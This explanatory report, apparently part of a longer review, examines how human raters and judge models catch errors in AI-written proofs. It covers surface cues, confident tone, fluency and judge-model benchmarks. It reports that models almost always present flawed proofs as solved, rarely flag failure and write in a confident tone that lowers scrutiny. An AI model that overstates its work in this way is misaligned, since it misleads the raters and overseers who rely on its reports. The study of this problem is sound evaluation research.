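The team also compared a judge model's scores with and without reference material. In 16 of the 20 largest disagreements, the proof looked sophisticated but contained a fundamental logical error. These examples of a judge model's errors don't measure how often people make the same mistake.

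### Whether raters identify the real flaw

A rater can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. The rejection is still correct, but a step label or written justification based on that reason would be wrong. The rater might also have rejected a correct proof on the same grounds.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects long answers in several fields together with experts' descriptions of their flaws. In one example, a program should print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains, but it skips any height equal to the one before. An argument defending the program includes the claim that this skip does not affect correctness. Both annotators identified that claim as the flaw, because the program prints too few heights when two of the tallest mountains are equally high.

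The table shows how often additional experts rejected flawed material and how often their explanations matched the recorded flaw. For the arguments about programs, one annotator's comments were checked against the other's, which served as the record. For surgery, the rejection rate is based on the majority vote of three clinicians.

| Material | Flawed items rejected | Recorded flaw identified |
|---|---|---|
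| Arguments about programs | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | 81.6% | 58.7% |
| Sentences in surgical arguments | 89.7% | 84.6% |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban grammar | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The experts' explanations did not match the recorded flaw for about a third of the flawed arguments about programs that they rejected. For Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar, the rates of rejection and of matching explanations were equal, perhaps because explicit rules make it easier to say exactly what is wrong. The experts did worst on medical questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4, where a clinician rejected only 44.4% of flawed answers and explanations matched the recorded flaw in 34.4% of the cases tested.

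A mismatch does not always mean that the expert was wrong. An argument can have several flaws, and the record might include only one annotator's comments. A language model compared the explanations, with instructions to count two as matching only if both explicitly mentioned the same errors. Two experts who described the same problem in different terms could therefore be counted as disagreeing.

The match rate was lowest, at 26.4%, for flawed arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program. A correct conclusion gives the reader less reason to search for a mistake, as in the false proof about primes. But the rate was also low partly because the annotators disagreed about whether the argument had a flaw at all. In most of these cases, only one of the two annotators had noticed any flaw, so Recchia and colleagues used that person's comments as the record and tested the other annotator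 against them.

The dataset includes mathematical solutions with planted errors, but no comparable human results for them. Recchia and colleagues showed a language model both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the recorded error in 92.6% of cases. A rater who sees only the flawed solution has a much harder task, without the correct version to show exactly what is missing.

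## Surface cues that do signal an error

Checking every step of a proof is slow, so raters would benefit from knowing which proofs need the closest reading. A surface cue is a feature that a rater can see without checking the argument, such as wording or length. Some cues are more common in wrong outputs than in correct ones. But most measurements of these cues come from raw traces, the text that a reasoning model generates while it works on a problem, including false starts. Raters often see only the finished write-up that follows.

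### How much a cue reveals

Two numbers describe a cue. Its coverage is the share of wrong outputs that show it. Its likelihood ratio compares that share with the share of correct outputs that show it:

likelihood ratio = P(cue | wrong) / P(cue | correct)

A cue with a ratio of 1 carries no information, because it is equally common in both groups.

An admission of failure probably has a very high ratio, since a model that says it could not prove a result has rarely proved it. But the 114 admissions that Dekoninck and colleagues found cover less than 7% of the wrong solutions. The prompt told every model to say clearly when it was unsure of a step, yet all but five admissions came from o3, so a rater would almost never see this cue from the other five models. If 57% of proofs are wrong and no correct proof contains an admission, a proof without one still has a 55% chance of being wrong.

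Words of doubt are much more common. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) studied raw traces from DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on questions from Omni-MATH and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many fields. The top five words associated with lower accuracy for both models on both sets were "complexity", "guess", "stuck", "hard" and "involved". A simple rule then flagged any trace that contained at least one of them.

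For comparison, the team flagged answers based on the model's stated confidence, so an answer with a stated confidence of 90% had a 10% chance of being flagged. The table shows both methods on test sets with equal numbers of wrong and correct answers.

| Cue and question set | Wrong answers flagged (coverage) | Correct answers flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five words, Omni-MATH | 61% | 31% | 2.0 |
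| Five words, Humanity's Last Exam | 66% | 44% | 1.5 |
| Low stated confidence, Omni-MATH | 7% | 4% | 1.8 |
| Low stated confidence, Humanity's Last Exam | 1% | 0% | – |

On Omni-MATH the two cues have similar ratios, but the words flag about nine times as many wrong answers.

Bayes' rule turns a likelihood ratio into the chance that a particular answer is wrong:

odds of being wrong, given the cue = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

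The two models got about 30% of the Omni-MATH problems wrong, so the odds of an error before checking for the cue are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.98, the unrounded ratio for the five words, gives odds of 0.85, which is an error probability of 0.85/1.85, or 46%. For a trace with none of the words, the same calculation gives 19%. A rater can use the cue to decide what to read first, but more than half of the flagged answers are correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, where about 91% of answers are wrong, the cue raises the probability of an error only to 94%.

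The five-word rule has a d′ of about 0.79 when used to judge Omni-MATH answers, close to the 0.75 that crowd workers achieved when distinguishing explanations with omissions from clean ones. The team seems to have chosen the words from the same collection of traces as the test sets, so the rule may do worse on new material.

### Words of doubt and the difficulty of the problem

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues point out that doubtful words may just be more common on harder problems. Suppose, for example, that half the problems are easy, and a model solves 90% of them and writes "stuck" in 10% of its traces. It solves 30% of the hard ones and writes "stuck" in 60% of its traces. Within each group, the word is equally common in correct and wrong answers, so it doesn't help identify the wrong ones. Over the whole set, however, it appears in 54% of wrong answers and 22.5% of correct ones, a ratio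 of 2.4 that comes entirely from the difference in difficulty.

A cue of this kind shows only that the problem was hard for the model. It can't help a rater choose between eight answers to the same problem, which is the comparison that group relative policy optimization makes.

To rule out difficulty, researchers have to compare answers to the same problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) makes this comparison for raw traces and also adjusts for length. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, correct attempts contained about 0.44 fewer hedging words per 1,000 characters than wrong ones. On a second reasoning task, the difference was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance. The density of self-corrections did not differ reliably on either task. Doubt may therefore help signal an error even after accounting for difficulty, but this evidence comes from outside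 mathematics and does not give a likelihood ratio.

How strongly a word signals an error also depends on the model. When R1's trace for an Omni-MATH problem contained a form of "guess", its accuracy was about 30%, or 0.42 times its average. For Claude, the accuracy was about 55%, or 0.80 times its average. The share of sentences with a hedge such as "perhaps" or "might" correlated only weakly with accuracy on Omni-MATH, at −0.24 for R1 and −0.14 for Claude. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found no reliable sign of a correct answer. The only word associated with higher accuracy throughout was "so", probably by chance.

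A "wait" near the end of a trace may precede a check that changes nothing, even though it looks like a sign that the model is reconsidering. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in a trace after which the model no longer changes its answer. In three models, it finds that words such as "wait" and "but" are among the most frequent markers both before and after that point.

### Length compared with other answers to the same problem

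Length can separate wrong outputs from correct ones better than wording does. A common measure is the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output is longer than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports values from 0.838 to 0.929 for eight models on MATH-500 competition problems. Length separated errors as well for models without special training in reasoning as for those with it. Models without this training usually write no separate trace, so their outputs are closer to what a rater reads.

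This success comes partly from problem difficulty, since harder competition problems need longer solutions and produce more errors. The AUROC was lower on other kinds of question in all eight models, by between 0.079 and 0.220. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found no link between trace length and accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam.

Question difficulty does not fully explain why longer traces are more often wrong. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 raw traces per question from each of ten models, on 300 competition problems and 198 science questions. To compare only answers to the same question, they subtracted each question's average length and accuracy from those of its traces. For most models, shorter traces were still more often correct. This link was most consistent on harder mathematics problems and mixed on easier ones, where a model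 can succeed in several ways.

Other comparisons within a problem agree. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the shortest trace for a question was up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate than the longest. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), wrong answers from two small models derived from R1 were on average more than 5,500 tokens longer than correct answers to the same problem. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

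Some long traces are wrong only because the model ran out of space before it finished. However, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) finds that longer responses to six sets of mathematics problems are more often wrong even when they are complete, although it does not compare answers problem by problem. The trend is stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions.

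Length is much less useful for judging a single output. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four sets of questions, but the lengths of the two groups overlapped heavily. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) finds many grade-school problems where one model's shortest answer was wrong and its shortest correct answer was the second or third shortest.

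To use length well, a rater needs several answers to the same problem from the same model, because some models write more than others. A rater who grades one proof at a time doesn't have them. No study seems to have measured length as a cue in finished, expert-graded proofs either. Shorter proofs could even be more likely to be wrong, because leaving out a necessary step shortens a proof.

### Abandoned attempts and changes of direction

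Feng and colleagues suspected that length predicts errors mainly because long traces contain more failed attempts. They had a language model turn each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark the steps in abandoned attempts. The share of such steps predicted errors more consistently than length did. Among traces answering the same question, those with a higher share were less likely to be correct. This held for all ten models, in both mathematics and science.

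Two experiments suggest that failed attempts also cause errors, seemingly because an abandoned idea continues to influence the reasoning after it. In one, generating 64 answers to each problem and picking the one with the smallest share of failed steps raised accuracy on a set of competition problems by up to 10%. In the other, the model reached the right answer considerably more often when it continued from wrong traces with the failed attempts deleted.

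However, abandoning an attempt is often the right decision. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked which lines of reasoning were still open at each step while a small model, Qwen3-8B, solved logic puzzles, arithmetic puzzles and planning tasks. The paper tested words such as "alternatively" as a sign that the model was giving up too early on an approach that could still work. Human annotators confirmed only 27% of the flagged steps. In half of the flagged steps, the model was leaving an approach that could no longer succeed.

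Li and colleagues also compared traces of the same length on the same task. Giving up on an approach that could still work multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by only 1.07, while deriving a result that did not follow from the earlier steps multiplied them by 2.90. A reader has to check the reasoning to notice an invalid step like this, so it is not a surface cue.

The two studies are compatible. Feng and colleagues counted all failed attempts, justified or not, while Li and colleagues isolated the premature ones. Li and colleagues also compared traces of equal length, which excludes any harm that failed attempts do by making a trace longer. Both studies used raw traces. A finished write-up normally leaves out the failed attempts, so its reader can't count them.

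### Phrases that track confidence instead of correctness

A phrase can show how confident a model is in its answer without showing whether the answer is right. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) examined this in seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions, most of them outside mathematics. They defined confidence as the probability a model gives its chosen option after its reasoning. They then fitted two statistical models to the phrases in the reasoning, one to predict confidence and the other to predict accuracy.

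The phrases associated with confidence only partly overlapped with those associated with accuracy. In a version of Qwen trained on R1's outputs, "really stuck" was associated with much lower confidence but had no weight in predicting accuracy. "Options hmm", which sounds hesitant, was associated with higher confidence, as were meaningless repetitions such as "option option" across several models. A zero weight doesn't prove that a phrase is uninformative, because this kind of analysis can drop weak predictors. Still, R1's accuracy on Omni-MATH was about half its usual level when "stuck" appeared, and this contrast is a reason not to reuse a list of warning words from one task on another.

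Ozaki and colleagues also tested whether the phrases cause the confidence. When they told the models to avoid five phrases that went with high confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in six of the seven models. But the gap also shrank in five models when they were told to use the phrases, which should have widened it if the phrases cause overconfidence. Some of the change may therefore come from adding any instruction about wording, which weakens the case for a causal link.

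*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that, on science questions, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in R1.

### Cues in finished proofs

Experienced graders watch for other signs in a finished proof:

- "clearly" or "it is easy to see" where an argument should be
- a theorem cited without a name or a precise statement
- a sudden change from detailed steps to a summary

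It is reasonable to expect cues such as "clearly", skipped work and loosely cited theorems to signal errors, because a model that can't prove a step can use any of them to get past it. But there seem to be no published likelihood ratios for these cues. Correct proofs also say "clearly", skip routine work and cite standard theorems loosely, so we can't tell how informative the cues are from wrong proofs alone.

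The Open Proof Corpus has thousands of graded write-ups, but they can't easily be used to measure how often unexplained "trivial" steps and untraceable theorems appear in correct and wrong proofs. The grading rules penalised both cues, which would by itself make them more common in rejected proofs. A fair test would need raters to judge whether each gap can be filled, without being told to penalise the wording. Researchers could then compare correct and wrong proofs of the same problem.

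Some cues appear in few outputs. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes cites the irrelevant olympiad problem G8. A rater who knows this can spot the citation at once, but it appeared in only about 2% of that model's 878 solutions and in none by the other five models.

### Whether model proofs are harder to check than human ones

Mathematicians learn many of the signs of competence they look for in a proof by reading human authors. Tanswell and Berg argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that these signs fail for proofs written by language models.

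Mathematicians often check a proof by looking at its overall idea and whether the methods suit the problem. They trust the author with the routine parts, which works reasonably well because human mistakes tend to occur in familiar places. A language model can make mistakes anywhere, including in standard passages that any competent mathematician would get right, yet it writes like authors who have earned that trust. The reader therefore has to stay alert on every line, which people do badly. Tanswell and Berg add that this gets harder as models improve, because attention slips when errors are rare. They conclude that human checking cannot give a model's proof the kind of justification that mathematics requires.

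Evidence from graded proofs supports part of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the equal angles of a triangle wrong in a routine step, where a trusting reader would not look. Models also fail without flagging it, and a reader who takes the lack of a warning as a good sign will be misled. Fluent and confident writing can mislead readers too.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Models' mistakes are partly predictable, since graders keep finding the same faults, such as generalising from examples or calling a crucial step trivial. Raters can learn these patterns as they learned the patterns in human mistakes, and three of the most active raters for the Open Proof Corpus had graded model-written proofs before. It is also unclear how much mathematicians rely on trust. Tanswell and Berg acknowledge that eye-tracking studies, including the one by Inglis and Alcock, suggest that mathematicians read line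 by line. Readers who already check each line rely less on trusting the author, so it matters less to them if the author is a machine.

Tanswell and Berg concede that their claim about people's weakness at finding errors is too general to test directly. In a narrower test, the same raters could grade human and model proofs of the same problems, with known errors of similar kinds, without being told who wrote them. A lower d′ for the model proofs would support the argument. The Open Proof Corpus can't be used for this test because it contains only model proofs, so there is no agreement rate for human proofs to compare with its 90.4%.

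Labels may still become more accurate as models improve, even if rare errors are harder to catch. In the first section's example, about 22% of the proofs that the rater accepted were wrong. Suppose better models reduce the number of wrong proofs from 57 to 10 in 100, and the rater becomes so inattentive that they accept all 10. About 10% of the accepted proofs are then wrong. The improvement lasts only as long as the problems do not get harder.

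## How fluent writing and confident tone change human verdicts

Wording, length and layout can influence a rater's verdict even when they are weak signs of whether an argument is right. Most of the evidence about human readers comes from short texts and non-specialists, because few experiments have used long proofs.

### Why polish can stand in for checking

Few raters have time to check a long argument in detail. The detailed labelling by Pandit and colleagues took at least two and a half hours per solution. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check a pair of texts for errors. Median pay across their experiments was over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical check took less than three minutes.

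Raters who run short of time or attention still have to give a verdict. They often answer an easier question than the one they were asked, usually without noticing, which psychologists call attribute substitution. For example, they may judge whether the text reads like competent work instead of checking whether each step follows from the ones before it. Fluent sentences, a confident tone and a familiar structure all suggest competent work, so the rater records "correct". A reader who recognises the pattern of Euclid's argument in the false proof about primes can make the same substitution.

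Readers may mistake good writing for good reasoning because the two can feel alike. *Conceptual fluency in inductive reasoning* describes a model that the psychologists Alter and Oppenheimer proposed in 2009. They suggested that ease of processing feels much the same whatever causes it, so ease from clear wording can affect a judgement about something else.

Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008), in *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, found a similar effect in arithmetic. They showed people additions made of dot patterns and asked them to decide quickly whether the sums were right. People were more likely to accept a sum when the patterns were symmetric, whether or not it was correct. If symmetry had only made the dots easier to count, people should have accepted fewer of the wrong sums.

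A general impression can also affect answers to specific questions. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots and often mixed up the criteria on the form. For example, they lowered an answer's correctness score when their comment was about its depth. The evaluators belonged to the research team and there was no comparison group, so the study can illustrate this habit but not measure it.

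How polish affects labels depends on which outputs are polished. If all outputs are equally polished, the rater's impression of each one improves by the same amount. The rater then accepts more outputs, both correct and wrong, so c falls and d′ stays the same, as with the symmetric patterns.

Polish helps a rater only if correct outputs tend to be more polished. If it varies for reasons unrelated to correctness, it adds noise to the rater's impressions. The rater from the first section accepts 95% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones. If differences in polish double the variance of that rater's impressions, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √2 and d′ falls from 2.49 to 1.76. With the same cut-off, the rater then accepts 88% of correct proofs and 28% of wrong ones.

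### Fluent prose

The best evidence on fluency comes from papers written by people. For *Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023), professional editors rewrote 30 papers by doctoral students in economics. They spent about six hours on each, concentrating on the title, abstract and introduction, and the students checked that the edits preserved the meaning. Thirty economists each judged five original papers and edited versions of five others, without knowing that anyone had edited them.

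The economists rated the edited versions 0.2 standard deviations higher, or 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. The gain was larger for papers that were badly written before editing. The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, so the result applies best to quick judgements.

This experiment does not show that good prose hides errors, because it had no record of which papers were sound. Without that record, d′ cannot be calculated, and clearer writing may have helped the economists recognise real merit. The editors' guideline also included removing hedging and unnecessary words, so the edited papers probably differed in tone and length too. Feld and colleagues mention one earlier experiment of this kind, from 1980, which used the conclusions of only four management papers. In that experiment,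 better writing seemed to lower experts' ratings.

### Confident and hedged wording

Park and colleagues isolated the effect of tone in their study of moral judgements about images by changing a few words and leaving the argument the same. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used "likely" or "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely" or "it is evident that". They assigned the tone at random, separately from the planted errors.

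| Tone | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

In a regression that controlled for error type and scenario, confident wording multiplied the odds of reporting an error by about 0.61 compared with neutral wording (a log-odds coefficient of −0.49). A reader with a 50% chance of reporting an error under neutral wording would have about a 38% chance under confident wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed, so measuring only how much people trusted the explanation would have missed the effect.

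Park and colleagues may be right to conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny, but the percentages seem to include explanations without errors. The percentages average about 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of explanation in the study and well below the 58% for flawed ones alone. Some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. Readers may have changed their criterion, becoming more willing to accept every explanation, without getting worse at telling sound ones from flawed ones. But the drop was largest for explanations with an omission, so fewer false alarms are unlikely to account for all of it.

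Hosking and colleagues had found a larger effect with models from 2023. They told the models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different styles, then compared the factual errors crowdworkers reported with their own careful checks. They excluded refusals.

| Style requested | Texts where crowdworkers reported a factual error | Texts where the researchers found one |
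|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, yet they reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most.

Each instruction produced new content, so the texts differed in more than tone. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style, so the differences between styles in their own column could be due to chance. The gap between the two columns for assertive texts is too large to be due to chance, although the researchers were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis.

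Confident wording can also be useful if it matches what the model knows. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants estimated the chance that a model's answer to a general-knowledge or exam question was right. The model's explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and participants gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident.

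The researchers then kept only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, measured from the probability the model assigned to its answer. In these cases, participants told right answers from wrong ones better than participants who had read the models' default explanations. A confident tone misleads when a model uses it regardless of how likely it is to be right. The earlier finding that models almost always present a proof problem as solved suggests that raters of proofs often face this kind of misleading tone.

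### Length

Steyvers and colleagues also varied length. For some questions, participants saw only the answer with a statement of confidence, about nine words in total, while for others they also saw a short or long explanation. The median long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Each of the 179 participants judged 40 answers in a mix of styles.

Participants were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. But the extra text did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. The AUROC, the chance that a participant rated a random correct answer above a random wrong one, averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The statistical evidence moderately favoured no difference between the two.

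These participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers. On the multiple-choice questions they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model. A mathematician can check the extra detail in a longer proof, so it may improve an expert's verdict even though it did not help these readers. But even the long explanations were far shorter than most olympiad proofs, which take more effort to check and so give a rater more reason to rely on an impression.

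Other studies have similar results but can't separate the effect of length from that of content. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem. The three evaluators in Oliveira and colleagues' study tended to treat length, density and the number of references as signs of quality. One chatbot used 1,551 words to answer a question about bus passengers' rights and another used 386, but the analysts found no matching difference in quality. The evaluators rarely objected to irrelevant material and often seemed to value it. They also gave good scores to some answers whose references were broken or unrelated to the question.

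A rater of proofs could make the same mistake with a long calculation or a list of cited theorems. The grading rules of the Open Proof Corpus reasonably penalise models for leaving out long computations, but this also encourages raters to reward a computation for being there. A rater following those rules has to check that the computation is correct as well as present.

### Layout and mathematical notation

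The layout of an equation can change how well people check it. In *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, Landy and Goldstone (2007) asked people whether algebraic equations were valid. In four experiments, they used visual and other non-mathematical cues to group the symbols, either in line with the order of operations or against it. For example, writing 2+3 × 4 with the 2 and 3 close together may lead a reader to add before multiplying. People were most accurate when the grouping matched the mathematics, and the grouping had a larger effect when the answer depended on the order of operations.

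Layout can therefore improve or impair a rater's ability to read a single line correctly. The symmetric dot patterns had a different effect, making people accept more sums, whether correct or incorrect. Neatly typesetting a proof could have both effects, making each line easier to check and the whole proof look more trustworthy.

Mathematical notation can impress readers even when it means nothing. In the *Nonsense math effect* study, Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with experience of reading research to rate two abstracts, one from evolutionary anthropology and one from sociology. Half of the abstracts contained an extra sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper. People rated the abstracts with the equation more highly, according to Plus Magazine.

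According to Washington Monthly, readers with degrees in the humanities, social sciences or medicine were impressed by the equation, while those with degrees in mathematics or science were not. Mathematicians who grade proofs may therefore be less likely to be misled in this way. But the equation in the study had no place in the text, which made it easier to dismiss than a relevant formula with a false condition.

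No study seems to have asked people to judge model-written proofs that differ only in typesetting or layout, so it is unclear how much headings, numbered steps or well-set formulas change a rater's verdict. Comparing ratings of differently formatted outputs can't isolate the effect of formatting, because their arguments may differ too.

### Adding an explanation to an answer

Adding any explanation may make an answer more convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who would know the basic ideas but usually be unable to solve the problems.

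Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek's R1, four correct and four wrong, and decided whether each answer was correct. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random. Participants received $3, plus $0.25 for each correct judgement. The study assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
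- the answer with a summary of that trace by another model
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, which a model wrote after being told to explain why the answer was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, giving reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might be wrong

The one-sided explanations defended wrong answers as well as correct ones. In the two-sided condition, even a correct answer came with objections. For one correctly solved integral, most of the objections described mistakes that a solver could have made, such as a wrong sign, but that the solution did not contain.

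The share of wrong answers that participants accepted follows from two figures in the paper. Recall is the share of correct answers that participants accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct. Since half of the answers were wrong:

wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

With the reasoning trace, recall was 76.0% and precision was 57.9%. Out of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, participants would therefore accept 76 correct ones and about 55 wrong ones, since 76 is 57.9% of about 131. The table gives the result for each condition, with d′ and c calculated from the same rates.

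| Condition | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.4% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.3% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.0% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.5% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues also directly report how often people accepted wrong answers, and those figures are within about 1.3 percentage points of the ones above.

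The abstract describes reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative, because they make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The figures only partly support this. Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2. The lower c shows that participants became more lenient, but they also became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The one-sided explanation fits the description slightly better because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points, but it also raised acceptance of correct answers by much more than that.

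The abstract also describes the two-sided explanation as the only condition that improved people's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers. But participants who saw the trace had a slightly higher d′ and the same accuracy, 60.4%. Participants who saw the two-sided explanation did accept wrong answers least often, so it is worth considering as a labelling aid.

The paper's own measure of false trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share was highest, at 47.3%, when participants saw only the answer, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% in the other conditions. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure to participants knowing too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That is plausible, but it also means the explanations gave them some useful information.

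All of these differences are uncertain because the groups were small. Each condition produced at most 100 verdicts on wrong answers. Even if every verdict were independent, the difference between two conditions would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The largest difference in the acceptance of wrong answers, between one-sided and two-sided explanations, is less than 12 points. The trace's effect on correct answers only slightly exceeds its margin of about 13 points. The true margins are probably wider because each participant gave several verdicts, which are likely to be related.

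Palod and colleagues cite larger claims from earlier research that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that even a short explanation raised participants' confidence without making them noticeably better at judging. The trace may have helped more in the exam study because those participants knew enough to follow some of the reasoning.

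A rater of proofs differs from the participants in the exam study, because the rater has to read the argument to judge it and also knows more. Participants who said they already knew an answer judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation, but only 63.6% with the full trace. These subgroups were too small to show that a trace harms knowledgeable readers.

Participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. After each problem, those who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The one-sided explanations were rated helpful most often, at 83.0%, although a different model had written them afterwards to defend the answer.

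## How language models judge long reasoning

Experts are too slow and expensive to label every proof a model writes, so judge models do much of the labelling and people check only a sample. Dekoninck and colleagues paid about 40 cents a proof to have OpenAI's GPT-5 judge a test set of 292 proofs. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol to grade more than 5,000 attempts at olympiad proofs and had olympiad medallists check 50 proofs.

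### What a judge model receives and returns

Kong and colleagues tested judge models on VerifierBench, the dataset that contains the proof about the circle. They gave each judge a problem and a proof with numbered steps, and told it that another language model wrote the proof. They instructed it to accept any valid method, but to treat a claim as correct only if the proof justifies it. The judge then wrote an assessment, listed the errors and gave the number of the first wrong step. An empty list counted as accepting the proof.

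Other prompts give the judge model more help. Hasan and colleagues included a reference solution and allowed only four scores: 7 for a complete proof, 6 or 5 for a proof with one or two small defects, and 0 for everything else. This kept the judge from giving partial credit to a broken argument.

Researchers compare language models' verdicts with those of experts. The two nearly always agree on final answers. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compare answers with a key. It accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 correct ones. Proofs have no such key, and agreement on them varies widely.

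### A human-level score and a much weaker one

On the Open Proof Corpus test set, GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 89.3% of proofs in a single attempt and on 90.8% when the majority verdict of five attempts was used. Pairs of human raters agreed on 90.4% of proofs, so Dekoninck and colleagues describe the best judge models as human-level.

The comparison is reasonable because both figures measure agreement with a human label, and mistakes in those labels limit both. But the human figure comes from different proofs, the ones that two people graded. With 292 proofs in the test set, GPT-5's score has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the difference of 0.4 points is too small to be meaningful. The machine-written lists of possible issues could also have biased the raters' labels towards the issues that models detect, but o4-mini, which wrote the lists, agreed with the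 raters about as often before the raters had them as after.

Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a judge model that rejected every proof would have scored 64%. GPT-4.1 scored below that, at 61.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.6%. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on the corpus's labels raised its single-attempt score from 70.7% to 83.8%, although its test proofs came from the same source as its training proofs.

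The results on VerifierBench, from July 2026, look much worse. The table shows seven of the eleven judge models that Kong and colleagues tested. The last two columns give d′ and c, calculated from the two rates.

| Judge model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 1.49 | −1.05 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 1.38 | −0.98 |
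| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 1.53 | −0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 1.50 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 1.32 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 1.42 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 0.82 | −0.03 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than six in ten invalid proofs, while GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted about a quarter. But their d′ values are almost the same, which suggests that the two models separate valid proofs from invalid ones about equally well and that Claude Opus 4.8 accepts proofs on much less evidence. If so, a stricter pass mark would bring its results close to those of GPT-5.5. This depends on the assumption behind d′ that the scores of valid and invalid proofs are equally spread.

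By the same measure, GPT-5 did far better on the Open Proof Corpus. Its accuracy was 90.8%, which would mean a d′ of about 2.66 if it made both kinds of mistake equally often. Dekoninck and colleagues do not report the two error rates separately.

### Why the two results differ

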